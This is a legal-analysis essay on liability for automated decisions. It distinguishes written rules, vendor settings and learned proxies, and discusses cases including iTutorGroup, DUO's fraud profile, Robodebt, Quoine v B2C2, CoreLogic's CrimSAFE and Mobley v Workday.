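# Written Rules and Learned Proxies in AI Liability and Enforcement

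## Three ways a criterion enters an automated decision, and what the law asks about each

Automated decision-making means using software to make or recommend decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview, a flat or a welfare payment. Two bodies of law apply to it. Discrimination law forbids decisions based on protected traits, such as race, sex, age or disability, and often restricts neutral-looking practices that disadvantage one group much more than others. Consumer-protection law forbids businesses to treat customers unfairly or mislead them. Judges and legislators developed most of this law for decisions that people made, and parts of it depend on what a person meant or knew. That is harder to establish for software, because a criterion can enter a program in more than one way.

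### One refusal, three origins

*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) gives the example of a woman who is automatically refused a loan because of the high school she went to, even though her income and debts were good enough. A lender's software can ignore race entirely and still refuse people over a school that closely correlates with it.

The applicant's school may enter the lender's decision through a written rule. For example, a credit manager lists schools whose former pupils seem to be bad risks, and a programmer adds the condition "refuse if the applicant's school is on the list".

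The lender may instead have bought software from a vendor that includes a setting for considering education history. Someone at the lender turned that setting on, so the lender chose to consider applicants' schools, but the vendor decided how the software would use that information.

Or nobody at either company ever gave the school a thought. The lender fed a training program its records of past loans, with the details of each application and whether the borrower repaid, and the program looked for the weights that best predicted repayment. The school came out with a negative weight. Machine learning, in the definition that *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) uses, is "an automated process of discovering correlations" between variables in a dataset, and nothing more than that has happened here. If the school earned its weight at least partly because it tracks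 race, it is a learned proxy. (How training produces such proxies is a subject for a later section.)

A model's training target, the quantity it learns to predict, also matters. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) distinguish software that applies rules people have already set down from models that learn to imitate past human decisions and models that learn to predict an outcome. A lender could train a model on its loan officers' old approvals or on borrowers' repayments. If it uses the approvals and the officers disliked applicants from that school, the weight does reflect a human intention, but it is the officers' intention and not that of whoever built the model. The scheme has no separate category for settings, but legal analysis needs one because settings divide a single choice between two companies.

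Real systems mix all three. Suppose a model gives the applicant 612 points before deducting 25 for her school, which leaves 587. The lender has set the cut-off at 600 in the vendor's control panel. Code written by an engineer at the vendor automatically refuses every application below the cut-off, and no human reads it. The 25 points are a learned weight, the 600 is a setting and the automatic refusal is a written rule. She might get the loan if the model ignored her school, the lender lowered the cut-off to 580 or a person reviewed applications before they were refused. If the lender's staff had chosen the 25 points and the other weights themselves, the formula would be a scorecard and the 25 points would count as a written rule. Massachusetts alleged that the student lender Earnest used a mixture of this sort, and the dispute ended in a settlement.

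### The claims she could bring

In the United States, a discrimination claim takes one of two forms. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected trait. The intent need not be hostile, so a lender that turns women away because it sincerely believes they repay less often is still treating them worse because of their sex. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification, regardless of intent.

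Courts decide disparate-impact claims in three steps, with the burden of proof shifting between the parties. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) illustrates these steps with an employer who wants stockroom workers to be at least six feet tall.

1. The applicants must identify the specific practice and show that it causes a substantial disparity. An imbalance in the workforce is not enough. Federal employment guidelines generally look for a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate. If 15 of every 100 male applicants reach six feet and 1 of every 100 women does, the women's rate is about 7% of the men's.
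2. The employer must then justify the requirement. In employment it has to be job-related and consistent with business necessity. Reaching the top shelves might do.
3. The applicants can still win by showing that a less discriminatory policy would meet the same need, such as buying step stools. In employment they must also show that the employer refuses to adopt the alternative, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009).

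For the refused loan, the applicant would show that the 25-point deduction lowers approval rates for Black applicants. The lender would answer that the school helps predict repayment. She would reply, if it were true, that a model without the school term predicts repayment about as well.

Whether she can bring that claim depends on the loan. The Fair Housing Act allows it for a mortgage. Other credit falls under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, where the position changed this year. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the rules under that Act, had inherited a regulation that had endorsed impact claims since 1977. But under its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the Act reaches a neutral criterion only when someone designs or applies it as a proxy "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by protected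 trait. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), gave the effective date as July 21, 2026 and thought it unclear whether courts would agree with the agency. A Justice Department opinion also challenges impact claims in employment, as Zheliabovskii (2026) reported in June in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*.

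As *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) points out, technical papers often mistakenly equate disparate treatment with having a protected variable in the model, and disparate impact with unequal outcomes. A lender with no race column in its data can still commit disparate treatment if it chose school as a criterion to keep Black applicants out. Unequal approval rates establish only part of the first step of a disparate impact claim.

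European and British law make a similar distinction, between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment because of a protected trait. It needs no discriminatory motive, and as a rule the decision-maker cannot justify it, although Education Scotland's *Equality Act (2010)* notes an exception for age, where proportionate treatment in pursuit of a legitimate aim is lawful. Under Britain's *Equality Act 2010*, indirect discrimination occurs when a "provision, criterion or practice" applied to everybody puts people who share a protected trait at a particular disadvantage, and the person applying it cannot show that it is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. Indirect discrimination does not require intent either, as Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) explains for European law generally in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms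 and artificial intelligence*.

The American and European terms match only loosely, especially for learned proxies. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) argues that most real cases of algorithmic discrimination would not count as disparate treatment under American law because nobody intended to discriminate, but that many could count as direct discrimination in the European Union, where the law asks about the "reasons or grounds" for a decision. The paper makes this point in passing to explain how it worded its survey questions, so it is a reading of the doctrine, not a count of decided cases. The contrast is still real, because one can ask on what ground a model refused somebody without asking what anybody intended.

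Consumer-protection law starts from the customer's injury. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) sets out the elements of unfair or deceptive acts or practices (UDAP). A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A practice is deceptive if it misleads or is likely to mislead, the consumer's understanding was reasonable in the circumstances, and the point was material. Intent is not an element of either. The federal prohibition is in the Federal Trade Commission Act, and all fifty states have similar statutes, though seven exempt most lenders.

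The applicant has a fair argument on avoidability, since she cannot go back and attend a different school. A deception claim would depend on what the lender told her. If it advertised that it looks only at income and debts, the 25 points make the advertisement false, regardless of how the school relates to race.

Unfairness and disparate impact can also lead to different results, and Gillis and her co-authors are right not to equate them. An impact claim fails if the lender has a good business reason and no less discriminatory alternative exists. An unfairness claim depends on weighing the injury against the benefit. If a school term improves predictions only slightly and nothing is available to replace it, the lender might defeat an impact claim but still be liable for unfairness. Whether unfairness covers discrimination at all is disputed.

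The last two claims come from the general law of civil wrongs. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and product liability makes a manufacturer responsible for a defective product. Courts have mostly used both for physical harm, so they fit a chatbot that endangers its user better than they fit a refused loan. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) ranks mental states on a scale from intentional through reckless and negligent to strict liability, which requires no fault. The claims fall on this scale as follows.

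| Claim | Mental state it requires | Whose |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment (US) | Intent to treat someone differently because of a protected trait; hostility unnecessary | The decision-maker |
| Disparate impact (US) | None | Nobody's; the practice and its justification are at issue |
| Direct discrimination (Europe, Britain) | No discriminatory motive; the trait must be a ground of the decision | Nobody's motive; the decision-maker's grounds are at issue |
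| Indirect discrimination (Europe, Britain) | None | Nobody's; the practice and its justification are at issue |
| Unfair practice | None | Nobody's; the injury to consumers is at issue |
| Deceptive practice | Usually none | Nobody's at the business; the test is how a reasonable consumer would understand it |
| Negligence | Carelessness: what a party knew or should have known | Each party separately, such as developer, vendor or customer |
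| Product liability | None under strict liability; design claims often turn on foreseeable risk and a reasonable alternative design, which comes close to carelessness | The maker or seller |

No row has a test based on knowledge alone. The closest example in credit law is the CFPB's rule on discouraging applicants, which covers statements that a creditor "knows or should know" would make a reasonable person expect worse treatment because of a protected trait. The same regulation therefore requires intent for a proxy but only carelessness for a discouraging statement.

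### What was the criterion, who chose it, and what did they know?

People who argue about automated decisions often confuse these three questions. "Our model doesn't use race" only partly answers the first, because a school can be a proxy for race, yet lenders offer it as if it also settled what they knew. "The vendor built it" addresses who chose the criterion, but not whether the lender knew what it was buying. "Nobody intended this" may be true, and it defeats a claim of disparate treatment, but most rows of the table do not depend on intent.

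A written rule, such as "reject if age is 55 or over", tends to provide all three answers at once. The criterion is in the code, the software's change history will usually show who added it and when, and anyone who writes that line knows that it sorts people by age.

The list of schools is a harder case. It names the criterion, and the credit manager plainly chose it, but the manager may have been thinking about defaults, race, or both. Motive is normally the difficult question in lending, since Regulation B already bars the use of any protected trait except age as a variable in a statistically derived credit score. It can also be unclear who chose a criterion, because, as Barocas and his co-authors observe, a programmer who has to automate a vague policy may end up making policy. Even so, an investigator can read a document and question a person about it.

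When the criterion is a setting, the lender and the vendor each have only part of the answers. The lender knows that it switched on education history but may not know how the vendor's model uses an applicant's school. The vendor knows how the feature works in general, but not who applies to this lender. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes the same position in hiring, where employers use tools "they did not develop, built on models they did not train", and carry legal responsibility without technical control. Regulators can address part of the problem by assigning a duty. Under Regulation B, a creditor whose scoring system rests on other lenders' data must validate it on its own data once it has some, no matter who built the system.

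With a learned weight, there may be no answer to any of the three questions. In the points example, one can at least read off the 25. In a larger model, the influence of the school may be spread over postcode, employer and thousands of internal weights, with no single term that represents it. No person chose the weight; the training program set it because doing so reduced prediction error. Barocas and his co-authors note that people argue about the criteria when they design a decision rule by hand, but mostly about the target when they train a model. There may therefore be minutes of a meeting about whether to predict default or late payment, but no record of a discussion about schools. If nobody looked at the weight, nobody knew that the school affected the decision.

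Hilbert would say that this gives up too early, because people chose the objective and the data, decided to deploy the system, and were supposed to monitor it afterwards, so the chain of human choices never breaks. Hilbert compares a model to a die. The maker of a fair die can't predict each roll, as they could if every face had the same number, but they still chose the distribution and are responsible for its foreseeable risks.

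This works well for negligence, which depends on foreseeable risk, but much less well for disparate treatment, which depends on intent. A developer who trains a model to predict repayment intends to predict repayment. It is foreseeable, perhaps even obvious, that a school might become a proxy for race, but foreseeing a result and intending it are separate rungs on Hilbert's own ladder.

The answers can change after the model goes into use. Regulation B covers proxies that someone "designed or applied" with the forbidden intention, so the inquiry extends to decisions made after training. Suppose the lender tests its model in March and finds that most of the applicants denied loans because of the school term are Black. If the lender keeps the term in April, someone has chosen to keep it knowing its effect. Their reason may still be repayment and not race, but there is now a person whose intention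 can be examined.

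## Rules written into the software

Written rules are the easiest criteria to find and, when they name a protected trait, the easiest to condemn. The best-known American example is an alleged age limit for online tutors.

### A birth-date filter

iTutorGroup was the brand name of three companies that taught English online to students in China. They hired thousands of tutors a year in the United States, who worked from home. In May 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, sued them under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged 40 and over. The EEOC (2022) alleged that the companies had programmed their application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that they had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age.

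One applicant tested the filter herself, according to the complaint, as HR Dive reported. She applied with her real date of birth and was rejected immediately. About a day later she reapplied with the same information but a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview. This is about the best evidence of a fixed rule that an outsider could gather, because she changed one input and got the opposite answer.

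The companies denied all the allegations. They also argued that their tutors were independent contractors, whom the Act does not protect. The case ended in a consent decree, a settlement that a judge makes enforceable as a court order. Under the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *Consent Decree* (2023), the companies agreed to pay $365,000, less than $1,830 for each rejected applicant, and admitted nothing.

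The companies had already stopped hiring American tutors. If they start again, they must interview any of the rejected applicants who reapply, and they may not screen by age or sex, or ask for a date of birth before offering a job. The EEOC will monitor them for at least five years (EEOC, 2023). A filter like this one cannot work without a date of birth, but removing it would have much less effect on a model that could estimate age from the year someone left university.

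No court decided whether the rule existed. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc* shows that the parties planned to investigate first whether the tutors were employees and then how the software had rejected people. They settled before the second stage. It is also unclear whether the alleged rule covered women who were exactly 55, because the limit is "55 or older" in the EEOC's press releases but "over the age of 55" in the decree's summary of the allegations.

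The press called it an AI case anyway. *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc. et al*, the case page on the legal news service Law360, lists an article headlined "EEOC Deal In AI Suit May Be Tip Of Enforcement Iceberg". The agency's chair had encouraged this by presenting the lawsuit as an example of why the agency had launched an initiative on artificial intelligence. But *EEOC's Settlement Challenging Simple Algorithm Provides Warning for Employers Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a note to employers from the law firm Seyfarth, points out that the complaint described only a form that asked for birth dates and software that rejected people by age. It did not mention AI or machine learning. A recruiter could do the same with a spreadsheet. For that reason, and because it settled, the case is poor evidence of how courts will treat a learned model.

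### Intent without malice

The EEOC's complaint, as quoted by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, alleged that a program "intentionally discriminated against older applicants because of their age". Software has no intentions, so the intent has to belong to whoever wrote or ordered the rule. Under two Supreme Court precedents that don't involve computers, the agency would have had to prove very little about that person.

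In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a pension plan that deducted 14.84% more from women's pay than from men's. Women live longer on average, so their pensions cost more, and nobody disputed the statistics. The Court still held that the higher deduction was sex discrimination, because the statute protects individuals. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that "even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" to disqualify someone it does not fit. Many women do not outlive the average man, and they took home smaller pay cheques throughout their working lives and got nothing back for it.

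The department's best argument was that it had used longevity, not sex. The Court replied that only sex explained who paid more. Its test was whether the employer would have treated the same person differently if her sex alone had been different. The tutor who changed her date of birth applied the same test to her age.

In *International Union, UAW v. Johnson Controls, Inc*, Justice Blackmun (1991) considered a battery maker's policy meant to protect foetuses from lead. After eight employees became pregnant while they had high levels of lead in their blood, Johnson Controls barred women from jobs that exposed them to lead unless they had medical proof that they could not have children. The appeal court reasoned that because the policy's aim was benign, it was neutral and merely had an unequal effect, so the company could defend it as a business necessity. Blackmun, writing for five of the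 nine justices, rejected this reasoning and held that a policy's explicit terms determine whether it is disparate treatment, whatever the employer's reasons for adopting it.

Intent here means little more than deliberately using the trait. A person who types "reject if age is 55 or over" intends to reject people for being 55 or over, and a court need not ask whether the motive was contempt, saving money or concern for the applicants.

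Once the rule is proved, an employer has few defences. It can argue, as iTutorGroup did, that the statute does not cover the people it rejected. Otherwise it will usually have to show that the trait is a bona fide occupational qualification reasonably necessary to the normal operation of the business. In Johnson Controls, Blackmun read this defence narrowly. The qualification must concern the ability to do the job, and the extra cost of employing women does not count. The company had also shown no factual basis for believing that all or substantially all fertile women would be unable to make batteries safely and efficiently. Title VII allows the defence for religion, sex and national origin, but not for race. The age statute has a matching clause, which the Court reads just as narrowly.

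Three justices agreed with the result but thought the majority's test was too strict. Justice Byron White wrote that a company might justify such a policy if it was reasonably necessary to avoid substantial liability to injured children.

iTutorGroup would have struggled even with White's version. Nothing about teaching English over the internet obviously becomes impossible at 55, and the alleged rule itself accepted men of 57. It also treated a woman of 57 worse than a man of the same age, which is sex discrimination on the *Manhart* test. The EEOC sued only over age, although the decree forbids both.

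The employer's beliefs can still affect how much it pays. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to order refunds of the women's past contributions, partly because the pension administrators might well have assumed that accurate mortality tables justified the difference. Under the age statute, a court can double an award of back pay if the violation was wilful, meaning that the employer knew it was breaking the law or recklessly disregarded the possibility. The EEOC asked for this extra award against iTutorGroup.

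### The fraud profile at DUO

Most written rules don't name a protected trait. Some look harmless, but others come close to naming one. For example, Massachusetts said that Earnest used a rule to automatically refuse loan applicants because of their immigration status.

DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, gave more money to students who had moved out of their parents' home. Some students claimed the higher grant while still living with their parents, and DUO sent inspectors to check. From 2012 to 2023, it used a risk profile to help decide whom to check. Its staff wrote the profile by hand, without training data or a model. Students scored as higher risk if they were in vocational education, were younger, or had a registered address close to their parents' home.

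These criteria include age, which is a protected trait in many settings, but not ethnic origin, which the dispute was about. Yet in 2023 Dutch journalists reported that the students DUO accused of fraud overwhelmingly had a migration background. Such students more often take vocational courses and live near their parents, so inspectors using a profile that adds up those features visit them more often. Inspectors who visit one group more often will also catch more fraud in that group, even if the underlying rates are equal.

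After an outside investigation, the Dutch government apologised in March 2024 and acknowledged that the checks had been indirectly discriminatory. The Dutch data protection authority reached a similar conclusion that November, and the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students. None of these actions was a court judgment.

Catching fraud is a legitimate aim, so DUO could have defended the profile by showing that each criterion was a suitable and proportionate way to find it. The agency had never properly established this. Its staff's experience suggested that the criteria worked, but that experience was weak evidence because it came from checking people they already suspected.

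With a written rule, it can be clear what the criterion was and who chose it even when nobody has noticed its effect. An official could have read the whole profile in a minute without learning that it fell more heavily on students with a migration background. Someone had to compare the profile with data on the students' origins to find that out. DUO's ignorance was no defence, because indirect discrimination does not require that anyone knew of the effect.

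### Robodebt and the officials who had been warned

A written rule can also be unlawful for reasons other than discrimination. Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The law based a person's benefit on what they earned in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. The software divided a person's annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

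Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. The formula spreads her annual income of A$26,000 evenly over the year, which puts A$1,000 in each of the thirteen fortnights when she had no work, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. The government expected people in her position to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

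This algorithm was very simple and worked as its designers intended, but the law gave officials no power to raise a debt on an average alone. In November 2019 the government conceded this in a test case, *Amato v Commonwealth*, and the Federal Court made orders by consent. By then the government had claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected roughly A$751 million of it. It refunded the money and cancelled the remaining debts. In November 2020 it also agreed to pay A$112 million to settle a class action.

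A government must repay money it had no right to collect, whether or not its officials knew that at the time. Their knowledge matters for the more serious accusation that they deliberately broke the law. When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved the class-action settlement in June 2021, he criticised the scheme severely, but he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful and thought a blunder was more likely than a conspiracy.

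A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported in 2023 that government lawyers had advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that this kind of averaging did not fit the legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet the following year did not mention averaging and indicated that the law did not need to change. Lawyers gave further warnings while the scheme was running. Members of the class action used this new evidence to appeal, alleging misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that requires an official to have known they were exceeding their powers or to have been recklessly indifferent to whether they were. The commission's findings are not a court judgment, and no court has ruled on the allegation because the government agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million to settle.

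The evidence of what officials knew was in memos, draft opinions and a cabinet submission. The code could not have shown it, because a division by 26 looks the same whether or not its author had read the legal advice.

### What a programmer has to know

Robodebt involved people who were running a program and had been warned about it. In a dispute over cryptocurrency trades, Singapore's highest court considered the more general question of whose knowledge counts, and at what moment, when two programs make a contract while their owners are asleep.

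*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal, concerned trades on an exchange where people traded ether for bitcoin. Quoine ran the exchange and also placed most of the standing orders that kept the market going. B2C2 traded there with software written almost entirely by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. The software calculated its prices from other people's orders. Boonen had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for selling ether when there were too few of these orders. The market rate in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether.

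That month Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update one of its programs, so the program stopped placing orders. Few orders were left on the market, and B2C2's fallback price took effect. Quoine's system then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. In thirteen trades B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, some 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

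Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake, which prevents a party from enforcing a contract if it knew the other side was making a fundamental mistake about the terms. In Singapore, the doctrine can also apply if the party only ought to have known of the mistake and also behaved unconscionably. But neither side knew that these contracts were being made.

Four of the five judges examined the programmer's knowledge. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so it could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do. Explaining why it offered ether at 10 bitcoin therefore requires knowing why he wrote that number. The trial judge had focused on Boonen's state of mind when he wrote the relevant part of the program. The Singapore Court of Appeal extended the period up to the moment of the contract and included the knowledge of whoever was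 running the program. Otherwise a trader could discover after writing the code that it was exploiting other people's mistakes, leave it running, and plead innocence. The lender in the earlier example, who learned in March what its school term did and kept it in April, would be in much the same position as that trader.

Critics of the trial judgment objected that a programmer cannot know about a mistake that nobody has made yet. The majority answered that he need not foresee the details. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. Boonen passed this test because he had put in the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 against unexpected events, and had thought a sale at that price unlikely. In any case, the majority held that the customers were mistaken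 about how the exchange would function, not about the terms of the trades. Quoine lost on breach of contract but won on the separate question of whether it had held the bitcoin on trust.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought this test almost impossible to meet, because a programmer would have to believe in advance that every possible sale at his price must result from an error. Mance would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. He considered the answer plain, since Boonen saw the trades the next morning and emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". He thought equity should allow the mistake to be undone, because this was easy to do and nobody had shown that it would hurt a third party. The majority had already called such a hypothetical inspection artificial, because the parties had chosen to trade through programs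 and had not bargained for a chance to review each contract before it became binding.

Mance's argument is stronger on results, since B2C2 kept a windfall that it immediately recognised as the product of a breakdown. The majority's test also favours programmers who don't think hard about when their code will run, though the "should have known" branch limits this. But the majority's test, unlike Mance's, lets a trader know in advance whether a contract will stand. It also keeps the inquiry on what real people knew.

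*Quoine* is a contract case and does not bind American or European courts in discrimination claims. Such a claim doesn't need it when the rule names a protected trait, because the rule's terms settle the matter. The case is more useful when a rule is harmless on its face but wrongful because of what somebody knew. Its approach was easy to apply because the program was deterministic and Boonen was both the programmer and a director of B2C2, so his knowledge could readily be treated as the company's. The trial judge expressly left open what should happen when a computer could be said "to have a mind of its own", a question for the later discussion of systems that learn.

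### Too simple to count as AI

iTutorGroup's alleged filter, DUO's profile and the Robodebt formula would probably all fall outside the European Union's AI Act, the 2024 law that sets safety and transparency duties for AI systems. Under the Act's definition, an AI system has to infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules defined solely by people. In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on this definition, which are not binding, and they likewise leave out software that simply executes instructions written by humans.

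A system can fall under the Act even if people wrote its rules. Under the guidelines, an expert system, such as an early program for medical diagnosis, can qualify if it reasons from encoded knowledge to a conclusion. It is therefore harder to tell whether the Act covers a large set of interacting rules than a single age limit. New York City's law on bias audits for hiring tools draws a similar line. The city's rules cover techniques in which a computer at least partly identifies the inputs or their relative importance, which a hand-written age limit does not involve.

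Without some such limit, a law on AI would govern every payroll program and spreadsheet. But the limit oddly lets an employer who writes "reject if age is 55 or over" escape the AI Act's duties on testing and record-keeping, while one who trains a model without using age may have to comply with them. The first employer is far more exposed to liability under discrimination law, which applies to a "provision, criterion or practice" whether it is in a neural network, a line of code or a handwritten note.

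## Vendor products and customer settings: who made the decision

In the cases so far, one organisation both chose the rule and applied it. A landlord or employer that buys screening software shares that work with a vendor, so after a refusal each company can truthfully point to something the other did. Two American lawsuits have tested this excuse at length. A tenant-screening company won the housing case after a trial, while a hiring-software company has so far failed to end the employment case.

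### A shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania

Carmen Arroyo rented a one-bedroom flat in Windham, Connecticut. In April 2016 she asked to move to a two-bedroom flat in the same building with her son Mikhail, who was in a nursing home after an accident that had left him unable to care for himself. WinnResidential, the national company that managed the building, screened him with CrimSAFE, a product of CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. CrimSAFE searches criminal records from more than 800 jurisdictions and reports those that match criteria the landlord has set. It returned "Record(s) Found", and the on-site property manager turned him down.

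The record was a retail theft charge from the year before the accident, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed in support of Arroyo in November 2023. The charge had not led to a conviction, and a Pennsylvania court withdrew it after Arroyo sent in her son's medical history. WinnResidential let him move in more than a year after refusing him.

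Arroyo settled with WinnResidential and sued CoreLogic under the Fair Housing Act. She argued that refusing applicants because of their criminal records has a disparate impact on Hispanic applicants, and that CoreLogic's product had made such refusals possible. In *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit based its decision on which parts of the screening process each company had controlled.

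| Setting | What CoreLogic offered | What WinnResidential had in place |
|---|---|---|
| Type of offence | Categories drawn up by CoreLogic | Theft counted |
| Severity and outcome | Felony or lesser offence, conviction or charge | A charge counted without a conviction |
| Lookback period | Up to 99 years for convictions and 7 for charges | Long enough to catch a charge about two years old |
| Who saw the full report | Every user, unless the landlord restricted it | Senior managers only; on-site staff learned just that a record existed |
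| Message shown with the result | Wording the landlord could change | The default, which told staff to verify the records and follow their own screening policy |

WinnResidential also decided whether to send a refusal letter, what to put in it, and whether to accept an applicant despite a record. It had hidden the full reports from on-site staff because its executives worried that leasing commissions would influence the staff. As a result, the person who refused Mikhail Arroyo could not see why CrimSAFE had flagged him, and did not follow the instruction to verify the record.

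Neither company wanted to take responsibility for the decision afterwards. The refusal letter stated that CoreLogic had not made it. But when Arroyo complained to a state agency, WinnResidential said it did not know the facts behind the criminal background findings because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports.

### Cause at the first step

The trial judge ruled for CoreLogic in 2023 after a ten-day trial without a jury, holding that the Act did not apply to the company. On February 20, 2026, the appeals court upheld the result but rejected that reasoning. The Act makes it unlawful to refuse to rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one, because of race or national origin. It does not list who can break this rule, and courts have accepted that banks, insurers, estate agents and local governments all can, so software vendors have no blanket exemption.

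Arroyo still had to prove that CoreLogic had caused the refusal, which is part of the first stage of any disparate-impact claim. The law requires proximate cause, a link between conduct and harm close enough to justify liability. In *Bank of America v. City of Miami* (2017), the Supreme Court held that this Act requires a "direct relation" between the conduct and the injury, and that foreseeability alone is not enough. Liability does not normally extend beyond the first step in the chain of events. The Court reasoned that housing affects so much of economic life that a single violation can have far-reaching effects, and Congress had not provided a remedy for all of them.

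The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit applied this first-step rule to CrimSAFE. CoreLogic supplied the platform, but WinnResidential configured it, chose which records mattered, limited who could read them and decided on the application. On this view, the refusal came several steps after anything CoreLogic did. The rule fits the Miami case better. There, the city wanted to recover tax revenue it had lost when allegedly discriminatory loans ended in foreclosures, a much longer causal chain than the one between a screening report and a refused tenant.

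Arroyo objected that CoreLogic could have prevented the refusal by leaving old records and charges without convictions out of its product. The judges answered that federal law lets screening companies report charges less than seven years old. They thought that making a company liable for reporting lawful information that a landlord might misuse would extend liability far beyond the first step in the chain of causation.

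Arroyo also argued that CoreLogic should be liable if the landlord, WinnResidential, had simply passed on CoreLogic's verdict. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a supervisor's biased complaints led a vice-president who did not share the bias to fire an employee. The Supreme Court held that the employer could be liable because the vice-president had relied on the supervisor's biased complaints. Lawyers call this the cat's paw theory.

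The appeals court said the theory applies when the decision-maker does not exercise independent judgement. WinnResidential had decided which records were relevant. CoreLogic had returned accurate records matching that description and told the landlord to apply its own policies. Even if those policies were discriminatory, they "did not originate with CoreLogic". The on-site manager was arguably a conduit for WinnResidential's executives rather than for CoreLogic.

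The decision was based on evidence from a trial. The judges did not decide whether refusing people over criminal charges is itself unlawful, because the claim failed before that question arose. They also dismissed a separate claim about Black applicants because the housing charity that brought it had not suffered an injury that would let it sue.

### The government's objection

The U.S. Department of Justice and the federal housing department had jointly urged the court to look at causation differently. They first argued that a landlord who turns someone down has already refused to rent, so making a home "otherwise" unavailable must include actions by people who do not make the final decision. The court accepted this part of the argument.

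The department then compared screening companies to insurers. Lenders require home insurance, so a family that cannot get a policy cannot get a mortgage to buy a house. Courts have held that insurers can violate the Act by refusing coverage, even though a lender could drop its requirement. The department argued that a clean screening report has similarly become a requirement for getting housing. But an insurer decides whom to insure by its own standards, whereas CrimSAFE matched people against standards the landlord had picked. The comparison is more useful against a vendor that judges applicants by its own standards.

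It also pointed out that landlords could choose only from CoreLogic's menu of 36 offence categories. Before the trial, the judge who later ruled for CoreLogic noticed that one category grouped some traffic accidents with vandalism, so a landlord could not exclude vandals without also excluding people who had been in those accidents. The point is a good one in general, because a customer controls only what the menu allows, but it did little to help the Arroyos, whose problem was a theft charge that WinnResidential could have chosen to ignore.

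The department's brief is strongest on how people used the product. CoreLogic had advertised CrimSAFE as a way to "free your staff from interpreting criminal records", but its reports came with a default message telling staff to interpret them. The department thought the landlord's control of the final decision was relevant but not decisive. It wanted the trial judge to examine how often the landlord departed from CrimSAFE's recommendations, how other landlords behaved and how CoreLogic marketed the product. That would have been a better test than the one the court used, because a message telling staff to verify the records does not show that anyone is exercising judgement if the landlord rejects nearly everybody the software flags.

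Even so, Arroyo might not have won, because a landlord that always follows a filter it designed is still following its own policy.

### Workday as the employer's agent

Workday makes software that thousands of employers use to collect and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through it from 2017 on and got none of them, according to his complaint. He alleges that he applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m., and that another job was much like the work he was already doing for the same company as a contractor. He sued Workday in federal court in California but did not sue the employers.

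Employment statutes, unlike the Fair Housing Act, specify who can be liable, and Workday argued that they do not cover software vendors. Judge Rita Lin let most of the case continue in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The statutes on race, age and disability all define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a company becomes an agent in this sense when an employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. Workday's use of software would not change this, because agency in the earlier cases depended on what the employer had delegated, not on how the agent carried it out.

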